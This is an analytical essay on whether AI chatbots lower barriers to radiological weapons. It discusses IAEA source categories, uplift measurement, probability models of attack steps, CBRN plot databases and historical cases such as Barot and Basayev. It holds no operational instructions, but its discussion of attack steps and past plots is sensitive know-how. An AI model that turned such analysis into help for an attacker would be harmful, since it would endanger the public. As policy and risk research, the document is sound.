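# Does AI assistance lower the barriers to radiological weapons?

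## What is a radiological weapon, and what would it mean for AI to lower a barrier to one?

A radiological weapon is a device or act that harms people or disrupts their lives through radiation or radioactive contamination, without a nuclear explosion. The best-known type is the radiological dispersal device, or dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material over an area. In 1948 a UN commission counted "radioactive material weapons" among the weapons of mass destruction, according to the United Nations disarmament yearbook for 1985. Three decades later the United States and the Soviet Union drafted a treaty to ban radiological weapons. In a UN record of the talks, the Soviet delegate said the ban would cover any device or radioactive material designed to act as a weapon of mass destruction by radiation, except nuclear explosives and the material they produce.

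That treaty never came into being. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 4, with 13 abstentions, for a resolution that asks states not to use, develop or stockpile such weapons. The Assembly's *Radiological weapons* (2023) also treats them as a category separate from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They are still on the Conference on Disarmament's *Agenda for the 2026 session*.

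A dirty bomb would probably cause what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls "mass disruption" rather than "mass destruction". The NRC, which regulates civilian radioactive material, says in its *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* that most such devices would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill, and that the explosive would hurt more people than the radioactivity. The main damage would be contamination, fear and the cost of the clean-up.

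Unlike a radiological weapon, a nuclear weapon draws its energy from a chain reaction in fissile material (certain forms of uranium or plutonium). According to the NRC, its explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb's. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), an assessment of US strategy by the country's main scientific advisory body, rates the technical barriers to a radiological device as much lower than those to a nuclear one, because the device requires less technical knowledge and the material is more available and often less secure.

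Sabotage of a nuclear plant could also spread radiation without a nuclear explosion. Analysts usually treat it as a separate problem because the saboteur does not have to obtain or carry away any material, but does have to overcome the plant's guards, backup safety systems, and rules requiring two or three people to be present for sensitive work. A radiological exposure device is a radiological weapon, but it is not a dirty bomb because it irradiates people, typically without their knowledge, and does not spread radioactive material.

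Public warnings often don't distinguish radiological weapons from other nuclear threats. UN Geneva's *Nuclear terror threat ‘has never been so high’* (2026) acknowledges that "nuclear terrorism" has no strict definition, and the term can cover dirty bombs, strikes on power plants, stolen nuclear weapons and improvised nuclear devices. A claim that AI raises the risk of nuclear terrorism may therefore have little to do with radiological weapons.

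### Radioactive sources and their danger

The material for a radiological weapon would most plausibly come from a radioactive source, which is radioactive material made for use in medicine, industry or research. Hospitals use sources to treat illness, and companies use them to sterilise equipment and inspect welds. Many are sealed sources, in which a capsule or housing holds the material firmly in place. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets the international standards in this field, describes them in *Categorization of radiation sources* (2000).

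The basic measure of a source is its activity, the rate at which its atomic nuclei decay. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* defines it as A = dN/dt, where dN is the expected number of spontaneous nuclear transformations in a short time dt. The unit is the becquerel, equal to one transformation per second.

Activity alone does not settle how dangerous a source is. The harm to a person also depends on the type of radiation, the distance, the length of exposure and whether the material is outside the body or has got inside it. For that reason the IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* (2005) ranks sources by risk, in five categories. The NRC's *Categories of radiation sources* puts the ranking in terms of what could happen to a person if nobody managed or secured the source properly:

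| Category | Danger to a person |
|---|---|
| 1 | Permanent injury likely after more than a few minutes of contact; death probable after a few minutes to an hour close to the unshielded material |
| 2 | Permanent injury possible after minutes to hours; death possible after hours to days |
| 3 | Permanent injury possible after hours; death possible, though unlikely, after days to weeks |
| 4 | Temporary injury possible, though unlikely, after many weeks; permanent injury very unlikely |
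| 5 | No permanent injury |

A high-activity source is at the top of this scale and is dangerous to anyone who handles it unprotected. Such sources are a small part of what is in use. The NRC and the US states that share its work administer more than 22,000 licences for radioactive material, and the NRC says the vast majority of that material would not be useful in a dirty bomb. Strong sources are also hard to misuse because their radiation endangers a thief before anyone else.

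### What stands in the way

A barrier is anything that makes an attacker likely to fail at a step towards a weapon or give up on it. Three barriers are disputed in the debate over AI: obtaining a strong enough source, handling it without taking a fatal dose, and dispersing the material effectively. Planning and avoiding detection are two more barriers, which apply throughout the attempt.

Planning consists largely of finding and judging information, which language models are built to help with. A radioactive source is a physical object in someone else's custody, and advice alone does not change that. Handling and dispersal fall somewhere between, since they require knowledge but also equipment, practice and physical risk. How much AI matters overall therefore depends on which barrier is binding, meaning which one limits the overall chance of success so much that easing the others changes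 little.

The attacker's aim also matters, because contaminating a place and frightening a city is easier than injuring many people with radiation, and the same help could be enough for the first but far too little for the second. Estimates of AI's effect are hard to compare unless they state which outcome counts as success. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, uses a high threshold, with every chemical, biological and radiological scenario involving an attack intended to cause 100 or more casualties. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A study with that threshold could miss help that matters only for disruption, which is the more likely result of a real dirty bomb.

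AI could also make an attack worse without making it easier to carry out. When the National Academies committee discussed AI, its main concern was disinformation that exploits the public's dread of radiation and discourages people from following life-saving advice. Such disinformation would increase what an attacker gains from an attack, or even from an empty threat, and could make attempting one more attractive, but it would not help anyone obtain a radioactive source.

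### Uplift and baseline

Researchers call the help that counts "uplift". It is the increase in what a person can do with AI, compared with what the same person could do with other available tools. Those other tools are the baseline. As a rough formula, for any given task:

uplift = (chance of success with AI) − (chance of success with the baseline tools alone)

The second term is easy to forget. Suppose someone learning to machine metal parts asks a chatbot which cutting speed suits aluminium, and it gives the right figure. A search engine gives the same figure on its first page of results, so the chatbot has saved the learner a few minutes at most. They could have done the same work without it, so the uplift is close to zero however good the answer was.

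Suppose next that the part comes out with a rough surface. The learner describes the fault, uploads a photograph, tries the chatbot's remedy, reports back and gets a second suggestion. No web page covers this particular part. The chatbot may be providing some of the help an experienced colleague would, and if the learner would otherwise have given up, the uplift is real. In *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, Stewart (2024) uses flaws in a machined part as his example of technical assistance. He distinguishes this from brainstorming the steps of a process, which he thinks adds little to books and the web. He also asks whether a model merely repackages what is online or can pass on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that manuals leave out and people normally learn by doing.

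A transcript of a chatbot giving accurate answers about radiation is therefore weak evidence of uplift. It shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a person gets further with it. Testing that requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

The choice of baseline can change the result, and developers use different ones. Gupta and colleagues gave their comparison group the internet through a traditional search engine. They also note that Meta's safety framework includes existing AI in the baseline, along with textbooks and the internet. Comparing a new model with a search engine measures everything that AI adds, while comparing it with last year's models measures only its own improvement, which may be small even where AI as a whole has made a large difference. Each model in a series could therefore be judged acceptable against earlier models while the total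 effect of AI kept growing.

Company thresholds require more than a measurable difference. According to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon's threshold requires expert-level, interactive instruction that gives "material uplift" beyond public tools or research and enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. A model could help substantially with one step and still fall below that threshold.

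### Who is attempting it

Amazon's threshold concerns non-experts, meaning people with some relevant schooling but no professional training. For the radiological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had passed at least one college-level course touching on radiation but had not completed a degree in physics or a related field. They excluded people with no scientific training, reasoning that they could not act on instructions, and experts, reasoning that they could plan an attack without a model. This choice suits the companies' question of whether a model creates new attackers, but it is a less complete guide to the total risk, because an expert in one step can be a novice in the next, like a physicist who may know nothing about avoiding the police.

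A lone non-expert has the most to learn, and so the most room for uplift, but is also poorly equipped to use a model's help. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, interviewed specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Many of them said that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers. Such a user may also fail to notice when an answer is wrong. The study did not cover radiological weapons, which are less technically demanding, so the point applies less strongly to them.

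An organised group can divide the work, pool money and recruit people with the skills it lacks. If it already has a competent specialist, a chatbot may add little. But recruitment is risky because any newcomer might be an informer. A chatbot that let a group avoid recruiting an expert could therefore help it stay hidden, even if it offered only what an expert would already know.

An insider, whose job gives them access to radioactive sources, would have less difficulty obtaining one and may have been professionally trained to handle it. Any uplift from AI would have to come at some other step. Tests on students with a search engine therefore provide little evidence of how much AI would help an insider.

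States differ most because they have their own material and experts. According to *Why the World Should Still Worry About Dirty Bombs* (Potter, Bidgood and Notte, 2023), at least five states have shown interest in radiological weapons and four actively pursued them. Iraq, the Soviet Union and the United States tested them, but none chose to deploy them. *Death Dust* (VCDNP, 2024), a summary of a 2024 seminar on that history, reports that there are no known current programmes and that past ones had trouble both acquiring the right material and dispersing it.

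For a state, the relevant effect of AI would be to make an already capable actor more capable, which Bajema and Zarka call "raising the ceiling". A government could train its own models on classified data instead of relying on a public chatbot. Its decision to build a radiological weapon would probably depend on whether it saw a military use for one. States and other actors are not entirely separate, though. The National Academies committee warned that a state might supply a terrorist group with material and know-how, which would improve the group's chances far more than advice alone.

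### Two intuitions

People tend to approach this subject with one of two views. The first is that AI cannot supply the radioactive material. The basic design of a dirty bomb has been public for decades, and better instructions are of little use to someone without a source. The second is that AI can make a poor planner better. Many would-be attackers are not competent, and a model that catches their mistakes might make a hopeless scheme workable. Mauro Miedico, who directs the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre, leans towards the second view. He told UN Geneva that the threat has never been so high, and pointed to terrorist groups' use of new technologies and their recruitment of experts, including AI specialists. This is an official's judgement about nuclear terrorism in the broad sense, not a measurement. Both views could be true. A model could improve every plan and still leave the number of successful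 attacks almost unchanged, if nearly all of those plans fail because the planners cannot get a source. The views conflict only over whether better planning also makes a source easier to get, or helps the few people who already have one.

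## How can one tell which barrier is binding?

Analysts look for the binding barrier by breaking an attack into steps, estimating the chance that an attacker completes each one, and calculating how much the overall chance of success would rise if one step became easier. The result depends partly on how they combine the steps, and two simple models lead to quite different conclusions about AI.

### The product model and the gate model

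In the product model, an attacker has to complete every step, and the overall chance of success is the product of the steps' chances:

P(success) = p(planning) × p(obtaining) × p(handling) × p(dispersing)

Each p is the chance of completing a step given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones, so the figure for handling applies to someone who already has a plan and a radioactive source. The risk of detection has no term of its own because it lowers the chance of every step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes common risk thresholds across AI companies, uses the same structure for cyber and biological attacks. It notes that the formula is exact when the chances are conditional in this way, because it is then the chain rule of probability. The steps do not have to be independent.

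In the gate model, the overall chance of success equals the chance of completing the hardest step. This holds if anyone who could complete the hardest step could also complete all the others. For example, if only a very capable group could obtain a strong source, and any group that capable could also plan the attack and handle and disperse the material, then the chance of the whole attack succeeding would equal the chance of obtaining the source. Each step's chance here applies to everyone who might try the attack, including those who would have failed at an earlier step.

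Suppose the chance of success is 50% for planning, 2% for obtaining, 60% for handling and 60% for dispersing. These numbers are invented. Multiplying them gives an overall chance of 0.36%, while the gate model gives 2%. The table shows how each result changes when some steps become easier.

| Change | Product model | Gate model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36% | 2% |
| Planning becomes certain | 0.72% | 2% |
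| Planning, handling and dispersing all become certain | 2% | 2% |
| The chance of obtaining doubles to 0.04 | 0.72% | 4% |
| Obtaining becomes certain | 18% | 50% |

If AI made every step certain except obtaining the material, the chance of success in the product model would rise about 5.6 times, from 0.0036 to 0.02, but the attack would still fail 98 times in 100. In the gate model, the same help would change nothing, because the chance of obtaining the material already sets the overall result. Doubling only that chance would double the result in both models.

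Obtaining is the binding barrier in both, as the last row shows most clearly. Once obtaining is certain, planning becomes the hardest step and would be the next concern.

In the product model, doubling the chance of success at any step doubles the product, so raising planning from 0.5 to certainty has the same effect as doubling the chance of obtaining. The steps differ in how far their chances can rise before reaching certainty. Planning can only double, while handling and dispersing can each rise by a factor of about 1.7, and obtaining by a factor of 50. A modeller who sets a step's chance too high therefore understates any help AI gives there. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) discusses this problem for computer attacks. If a step is already at 100%, the modeller has to enter AI's contribution at another step or lose it.

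Headroom is only an upper limit on what help could achieve. Obtaining has the most headroom in the example, but advice might not help with that step at all.

### A bottleneck does not mean that AI adds nothing

In the product model, AI can raise the overall chance of success even if radioactive material is the bottleneck. The difficulty of obtaining a source caps that chance at 2%, however good the attacker's plan is, but the chance could still rise more than fivefold before reaching the cap. People who say that material is the bottleneck often conclude that AI adds nothing. That conclusion follows only in the gate model, or if AI does not improve the other steps either.

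Anterola and colleagues argue from their biological model that even very large gains at the steps that depend on information may not substantially raise the chance of success while the physical steps remain very hard. That is correct for the absolute chance. In relative terms, however, doubling the chance of success at any step in their formula doubles the overall chance, whether the step is easy or hard.

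Whether a model counts as dangerous can depend on which measure a threshold uses. Anterola and colleagues sketch a relative threshold for biological risk. It would apply when the estimated chance of success rose by more than a preset ratio, for example two, but only if the gains were concentrated at the binding steps. The 5.6-fold rise in the worked example would exceed that ratio but fail the second condition. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes an absolute measure, a rise of at least 25% in an attacker's chance of success, and applies it to any relevant stage of an attack. If that means 25 percentage points at a single stage, making planning certain would count because it raises the chance of success at that stage by 50 points, even though the chance for the whole attack would rise by less than half a point.

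The relative measure is also of little use for estimating how many attacks to expect unless one knows the starting probability. Suppose an insider has a 0.9 chance of obtaining a source, and all the other invented numbers stay the same. The overall chance of success is then 16.2% without AI, and would rise to 90% if AI made the other steps certain. The ratio is again about 5.6, but the absolute rise is 74 percentage points instead of less than two. The binding barrier for this insider is planning rather than obtaining the source. Which barrier is binding therefore depends on the kind of attacker, and an average over all attackers can hide the few for whom AI matters most.

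### A dirty bomb plot, step by step

In *A Risk and Economic Analysis of Dirty Bomb Attacks*, Rosoff and von Winterfeldt (2007) applied this kind of reasoning to a radiological weapon long before chatbots were available. They narrowed 36 attack scenarios to two that they judged plausible or likely, then used ordinary project-management software to map each plot's planning, preparation and execution as a network of tasks. They assigned each task an expected duration and a number of people.

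The researchers worked with a counterintelligence analyst to pick out the tasks most open to detection or disruption, and assigned each a chance of success. They used a statistical model to estimate how these chances would change with the number of people and the time involved. They then ran simulations that varied both, which gave a range for the overall chance of success.

Rosoff and von Winterfeldt put the medium-sized attack's chance of success at no better than 15–40%, and thought a larger attack was less likely to succeed. The chances are low because every task has to go right. Ten tasks with a 91% chance each, for instance, would give an overall chance of about 39%. They used only public information and called their estimates very preliminary and largely illustrative.

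Their range is far above the 0.36% in the worked example, but that does not make it a better guide to what a lone non-expert could do. They modelled an organised group with technical expertise and assumed it had already decided to try. They did agree on where to concentrate defences, concluding that the most cost-effective measure was to stop the plotters from buying or stealing the material.

Rosoff and von Winterfeldt's model also supports the point that a chatbot could help a group by reducing the number of recruits it needs by one. In the model, most of the risk to the plot came from people noticing it, and the chance of success at each task depended on how many participants it needed and how long it took. Finishing sooner with AI's help could therefore also improve a group's chances. Rosoff and von Winterfeldt did not consider AI, so the size of this effect is unknown.

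### Matching AI's help to the steps

A chain of steps shows where help would matter. It doesn't show what kind of help AI can give. Stewart provides a framework for that second question. He lists five ways in which a language model might assist with making a weapon:

- brainstorming a production process and what it requires
- giving technical assistance when something goes wrong
- writing code to test a design or simulate part of the process
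- designing parts
- sending designs to a manufacturing service

He asks whether a model adds anything to what is online, whether preventing the output would be proportionate, whether the law already restricts it, and whether control is practical when some models are openly available. He expects brainstorming to add so little that he thinks stopping models from doing it would usually be disproportionate. He is more concerned about code and simulation. Technical assistance can also fall under export controls when the recipient is a foreign national.

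Stewart sorts these forms of help by type, not by stage of an attack, so applying them to a radiological weapon takes some interpretation. Brainstorming applies mainly to planning, and technical assistance, code and design could apply to handling or dispersing. None of the five directly covers obtaining a radioactive source. The framework is about production, and a radiological weapon normally requires material that someone else has already produced and is guarding. Stewart says each type of weapon needs its own analysis.

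His assessment of what models can do is also old. In February 2024 he wrote that they seemed unable to generate working engineering designs, and he warned that such limits could disappear quickly. His questions have held up better than his answers, and they are most useful when asked about each step separately, because a model might help a lot with one step and not at all with the next.

### Attempts as well as success

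So far the calculation has been about a single attempt. The expected number of successful attacks also depends on how many people try:

expected attacks = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the number of attempts into the number of people who might attack and the number of attempts each makes per year. It treats these separately because AI could give more people a reason to attack, and could also let each attacker work faster.

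The two parts of the formula are connected, because people who expect to fail seldom start. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) gives the example that someone who thinks a weapon would take a year and have a 1% chance of working is less likely to try than someone who expects it to take three months with a 20% chance. His model of lone attackers trying to start an epidemic includes a scenario in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to do the laboratory work from about 1% to about 11%. He also doubles the rate at which these graduates try. With similar changes for other groups, the estimated annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. These are biological estimates with wide margins of error, and the numbers do not carry over to radiological weapons, though the link between expected success and attempts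 probably does.

AI could therefore increase the number of attacks without improving anyone's skills. A chatbot that made a radiological plot sound easier than it is might persuade more people to begin one. If attempts doubled and the chance of success stayed the same, the expected number of attacks would also double.

The opposite is also possible. Suppose ten people would each have had a 30% chance of carrying out a conventional attack, so that three would have succeeded on average. If AI persuades them all to pursue a radiological weapon instead, and each now has a 2% chance, the expected number of successes falls to 0.2. These numbers are also invented. The switch would reduce the total harm unless a successful radiological attack did at least 15 times as much damage. This comparison leaves out the damage that failed plots can do, such as injuring the people involved or starting a public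 scare.

Several independent attempts also raise the chance that at least one works, as Rosoff and von Winterfeldt point out. If each of n attempts has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Fifty attempts at 0.36% give about a 16.5% chance, and fifty at 2% give about 64%. A small rise in each attacker's chance would therefore be serious if there were many attackers, but its effect remains small if there are very few, as the record of radiological plots suggests.

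### Where the models can go wrong

The product model is only as accurate as its conditional probabilities, which are easy to get wrong when success at one step is evidence about the attacker. Reviewers of Righetti's biological model pointed out that someone who had mastered the hard laboratory work was probably unusually capable or persistent, and so more likely than average to manage the rest. He therefore raised his estimates for the later steps. He also notes that no such adjustment is needed if people get through the hard step mainly by luck.

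The same distinction matters a great deal for radiological weapons. A group that obtained a source through careful preparation would probably be good at other things too. If its chances of handling and dispersing the material were 0.95 each, AI help with those two steps could raise its overall chance of success by a factor of at most 1.1, compared with 2.8 if they were 0.6 each. This is close to the gate model, in which AI adds nothing once the hard step is done. Someone who found a lost source by accident would have no such advantage, so AI could make much more difference. An estimate that multiplied average people's chances at each step would describe neither case accurately.

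A second problem is that attackers can change their route. If there are several ways to complete a step, the attacker needs only one of them to work. For independent routes, the chance for the step is

p(step) = 1 − (1 − p(route 1)) × (1 − p(route 2)) × …

If any of three routes would complete a step and each has a 2% chance of success, the chance of completing the step is about 5.9%. Anterola and colleagues, writing about obtaining and delivering biological weapons, warn that treating such a step as a single obstacle understates the risk. For a radiological weapon, the formula could overstate the chance of success, because a failed attempt to get a source may end in arrest or injury, which would prevent a second attempt. Defences can also change which route attackers choose. Rosoff and von Winterfeldt expect terrorists to respond to new detection equipment by choosing methods that avoid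 it.

If some routes are easier than others, a better planner may choose an easier one. Better planning would then also raise the chance of obtaining the material, and the calculation that held that chance at 2% while planning became certain would understate how much AI assistance raises the risk. How much this happens in practice is one of the main disagreements about AI and radiological weapons, and the calculation can't settle it.

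The barriers may also change over time. Anterola and colleagues argue that physical bottlenecks in biology offer only temporary protection, because laboratory automation and design tools are starting to replace practical skill. That argument is weaker for a radioactive source, which is hard to get mainly because other people control it, and laboratory automation does not change that.

The answer also depends on how the analyst divides an attack into steps. Murray and colleagues find that smaller steps are easier to estimate and show more clearly where AI might help. But a detailed list will miss some ways an attack could happen, and experts may imagine different versions of the same step, so that their combined estimates describe no coherent attack. Splitting a step can also hide a binding barrier. If an analyst divided obtaining a source, which has a 2% chance of success, into four equally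 difficult steps, each would have about a 38% chance. None would look much harder than planning, at 50%, although obtaining a source would be just as difficult as before.

Small disagreements about each step also become very large when the probabilities are multiplied. An analyst who gives an attacker a 50% chance at each of 20 steps gets an overall chance of about one in a million. One who assumes 80% gets a little over 1%, about 12,000 times as high. Expert estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism vary widely. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) calculated a 29% chance of an attack within a decade from one plausible set of inputs. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) found estimates of the annual chance in the literature ranging from one in three billion to more than one in two.

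Downes and Hobbs conclude that such numbers are misleading because there are too few past events to test them against. They recommend using the models to find where experts disagree and what to investigate next. This is a sensible way to use the product model too. The overall chance of a radiological attack may be impossible to estimate well, but identifying the binding barrier requires much less precision. In the worked example, obtaining would remain the hardest step unless its true chance were more than 25 times the guess.

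The most direct evidence for ranking the barriers is the point at which real plots have stopped, but this evidence covers only the steps that plotters reached. A plot that ended because nobody could get a source shows that getting one was hard for those people, but not how they would have managed the later steps.

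## What has stopped radiological plots so far?

Most known radiological plots ended before the plotters released anything. The usual count comes from POICN (Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors), a database of plots and attacks by people acting independently of any state. According to Gupta and colleagues, it contains 42 radiological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. Three of them led to actual use. None caused 100 or more casualties, though one caused 50. Gupta and colleagues used these figures to set thresholds for their tests of AI, and they give matching figures for chemical and biological plots:

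| Agent | Plots with apparent intent to release | Led to use | Share | Caused 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 | 55% | 11 |
| Biological | 89 | 23 | 26% | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 | 7% | 0 |

By these counts, plotters have used chemical agents about 71 times as often as radiological ones, because there were about nine times as many chemical plots and each was nearly eight times as likely to end in use. If the 42 radiological plots had ended in use as often as the chemical ones, about 23 would have done so instead of three. If there had been as many radiological plots as chemical ones (387) and 7% had still ended in use, the total would have been about 28. The small number of plots and their high failure rate therefore contribute about equally to the gap. Few people seem to have wanted a radiological weapon, and something seems to have stopped most of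 those who did.

The 7% figure is imprecise. If the plots are like independent trials, three uses in 42 plots are compatible with a true rate from about 1.5% to 19.5%, at 95% confidence. Similarly, the absence of a mass-casualty attack among the 42 plots is compatible with a true rate of such attacks as high as 7%.

### What the database leaves out

*Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the database with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. Ackerman is also one of Gupta's co-authors. The database covers ideologically motivated events, so it omits most purely criminal cases. The count of 42 also leaves out what Gupta and colleagues call "protoplots", which are too vague to show that anyone meant to acquire a weapon. Their example is a laptop containing information on dangerous pathogens, with no other sign of a plot. They also exclude people who had a weapon but apparently wanted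 only to threaten with it.

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, maintains the successor to the POICN database. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the new database, which has 593 events up to 2024. About 57 of them (9.6%) involved radiological material. The paper gives radiological attacks and attempted attacks as 1.7% of events, which is about five if the percentage is of the 284 attacks and attempts of all kinds, or about ten if it is of all 593 events. The most recent radiological attack or attempt was in 2009.

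Binder's team worked only from public sources and did not interview investigators, so their data would miss plots that intelligence services broke up quietly or that plotters gave up without telling anyone. Another 42 such failures would lower the share of plots leading to use from 7% to under 4%. The data could also miss some successes. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) points out that victims of a hidden exposure device might discover it only when they fell ill. But unnoticed attacks are probably much rarer than unnoticed failures.

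The public record probably exaggerates the role of the police in stopping radiological plots, and understates how often plotters stop because they lack material or change their minds. Arrests lead to court cases and press coverage, while someone who looks for a radioactive source, can't find one and loses interest usually leaves no trace.

The data also cannot show whether experts do better than non-experts. START's separate database of individual plotters covers 541 people, of whom only 19 pursued or used radiological agents. Binder could determine the education level of only 148 of the 541.

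### How individual plots ended

Dhiren Barot's case is the most useful for judging whether better information would have helped a plotter. Barot, a British man who had attended militant training camps, wrote proposals for attacks in the United States and Britain for al-Qaeda or an associated group to approve. Police arrested him in August 2004, after officials in Pakistan found a computer containing the plans. He later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to murder. The Court of Appeal's *Barot v R* (2007) describes a radiological proposal as one of several subsidiary schemes. The main plan was a conventional attack using vehicles, and it was by far the most detailed.

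Barot's arrest ended the plot, but he had other problems. He claimed that he had received no funding and acquired no vehicles or bomb-making materials, and the prosecution had no evidence to contradict him. He also seems to have misjudged what his plans could achieve. According to expert evidence at the trial, the radiological project was unlikely to kill anyone, though it could have caused considerable fear and disruption. David Halliday, a forensic scientist, wrote that the documents drew on a wide range of published and online data, but that Barot appeared to have ignored or misread some of the relevant material, perhaps because he lacked scientific or engineering training. Halliday concluded that the plans, including the use of radioactive material, would probably have less effect than the plotters hoped.

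Barot therefore had plenty of information but interpreted it poorly. A chatbot can help with interpretation, so his case gives some support to the idea that AI could make a poor planner better. It is much less clear what he would have done with good advice. An accurate adviser would have told him that the radiological scheme would probably kill nobody, and a man intent on mass murder might then have dropped it. The trial judge thought the scheme was also meant to spread fear and chaos, and Barot may not have needed to change it for that purpose. In either case, the advice would not have given him money or material.

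He may not have wanted the advice either. A draft of his guilty plea referred the court to the experts' assessment of his plans, but he had his lawyer remove that paragraph just before entering the plea. The prosecutor remarked that Barot seemed, perhaps perversely, to want to avoid anything that made his plans look less effective. The appeals court considered the expert evidence anyway and cut his minimum term from 40 years to 30. According to JURIST's *UK appeals court reduces bomb plotter sentence* (2007), it did so because the conspiracy had not amounted to an actual attempt and it was unclear whether the plot was viable.

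Glendon Scott Crawford and Eric Feight, who lived near Albany, New York, were working on a device to irradiate people. Their plot failed because they trusted an FBI source who, the Federation of American Scientists reports, posed as a possible financer of the project and buyer of the finished device. Agents arrested the men in 2013 as they prepared to test the triggering system. The case shows how needing outside money, which a chatbot could not have provided, can expose a plot. It isn't evidence of how hard a radioactive source is to get, because their plan did not depend on one.

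A third plot ended when the wife of James Cummings, a neo-Nazi in Maine, shot him dead while he slept. Neither the police nor a technical problem had stopped him. In December 2008 investigators found dirty bomb components, related literature and radioactive material at his home, though officials said the material was no threat. Cummings had apparently collected all this without attracting the authorities' attention, and the plot might never have become public if he had not died. It is impossible to know whether he understood that he needed stronger material, or would have gone on to look for it.

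The Chechen commander Shamil Basayev got further than any of these men. In November 1995, after threatening to detonate radioactive containers in Russian cities, he told a Russian television crew where to find one in a Moscow park. According to the National Academies, the authorities dug up a small explosive package containing radioactive material. Basayev said he had wanted to show that his fighters could carry out such an attack. He had already placed the material in the capital, so his own decision prevented an attack. The threat had probably served his purpose by then. POICN's 42 plots exclude cases in which the only aim was to threaten, so this one may not be among them.

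Islamic State also had a chance to use a strong source. One lay abandoned in Mosul while the group occupied the city, and it remained a significant threat until its recovery in 2017, according to the *2019 Archive of the CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. The National Academies say the group had access to the material. Yet START's database has no radiological attack or attempt after 2009, so the group apparently never tried to use it.

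Islamic State had no general objection to unconventional weapons. Binder attributes the last big peak in CBRN attacks, from 2014 to 2017, to the group, and the insurgent attacks he discusses were overwhelmingly chemical. The group's members may not have recognised the radioactive source, may have been afraid to handle it, or may have seen no advantage in it over the weapons they already had. A chatbot could plausibly have helped them recognise or handle the source, but it would have made little difference if they didn't want it.

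These cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest more than one barrier. Barot had no material, and Cummings had material that officials considered harmless. Basayev, who commanded an armed group, and Islamic State both had material within reach but did not use it. None of the five cases involved someone who obtained a strong source, tried to disperse it and failed, so they provide almost no evidence about how hard dispersal is.

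### Whether plotters wanted the weapon

A simpler explanation for the lack of radiological attacks is that few groups have wanted to carry one out. Guns, vehicles and ordinary explosives are easier to obtain, more reliable and more likely to kill. If that is why plotters choose them, lack of interest limits radiological attacks more than lack of capability does, and technical help from AI would matter little unless it also made more people want to carry one out.

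Several facts fit this explanation. There have been few radiological plots, and Barot, who proposed one, put most of his effort into a conventional attack. Binder found that of 32 CBRN plots that plotters are known to have abandoned, at least 12 led to a conventional plot. He thinks many successful conventional attackers might have considered a CBRN weapon first, although nobody has shown this. In a footnote, he suggests that a government might reasonably choose not to push plotters away from CBRN weapons, because their conventional attack might be more likely to succeed.

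The evidence from abandoned plots is weaker than it looks, however. The 32 plots cover all types of CBRN weapon, and most events in the database are chemical. Plotters who give up on a difficult weapon and pick an easier one may also have still preferred the difficult one. Some switch back, as an Islamic State cell in Sydney did in 2017. It dropped a chemical plot, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then returned to chemicals before the authorities intervened.

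Motivation and capability are also hard to separate because a weapon's difficulty is part of what makes it unattractive. The best test is what people do when they already have access to material. Basayev and Islamic State both had access, and neither carried out a radiological attack. Theft of radioactive material with explicit intent to cause harm has historically been rare, according to NTI. Insiders are relatively common in START's separate database of criminal CBRN events, yet only two of its 71 events involved radiological material. This suggests that access alone seldom leads to an attack.

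*Radiological Terrorism* (2022), a report by the Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, argues that past cases show how easily non-state actors could acquire radioactive material illicitly. The report presents this as a reason for urgent action. But if material is easy to get, the lack of attacks is harder to explain by a lack of capability and more likely to reflect a lack of motivation.

Lack of motivation cannot explain everything, though. In the 42 plots Gupta counted, somebody apparently did intend to release an agent, yet 39 never led to use. Some of those plotters may have lost interest, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them did, given that more than half of chemical plots led to use. Binder describes insurgents' interest in radiological and nuclear weapons as exploratory and very limited. He attributes this to their lack of technical resources, but adds that their view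 of the weapons' relative value may also have played a part.

Low motivation probably limits how many people try, and policing and limited capability probably stop most of those who do. Low motivation is less stable than the other two, because a single group that wanted a radiological weapon badly enough would face only the practical barriers.

### What changed with the internet, and with AI

The spread of the internet is the closest historical parallel to the arrival of chatbots. It made technical information far easier to find, so if lack of information had been the main obstacle for plotters, plots would probably have become more common. Binder finds that ideologically motivated CBRN events of all types have instead generally declined since about 2000, with no more than ten in any year since 2017. This is only weak evidence about AI, because better policing may have hidden an effect of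 the internet. Chatbots can also explain information and correct mistakes, and Barot needed that help more than he needed extra documents.

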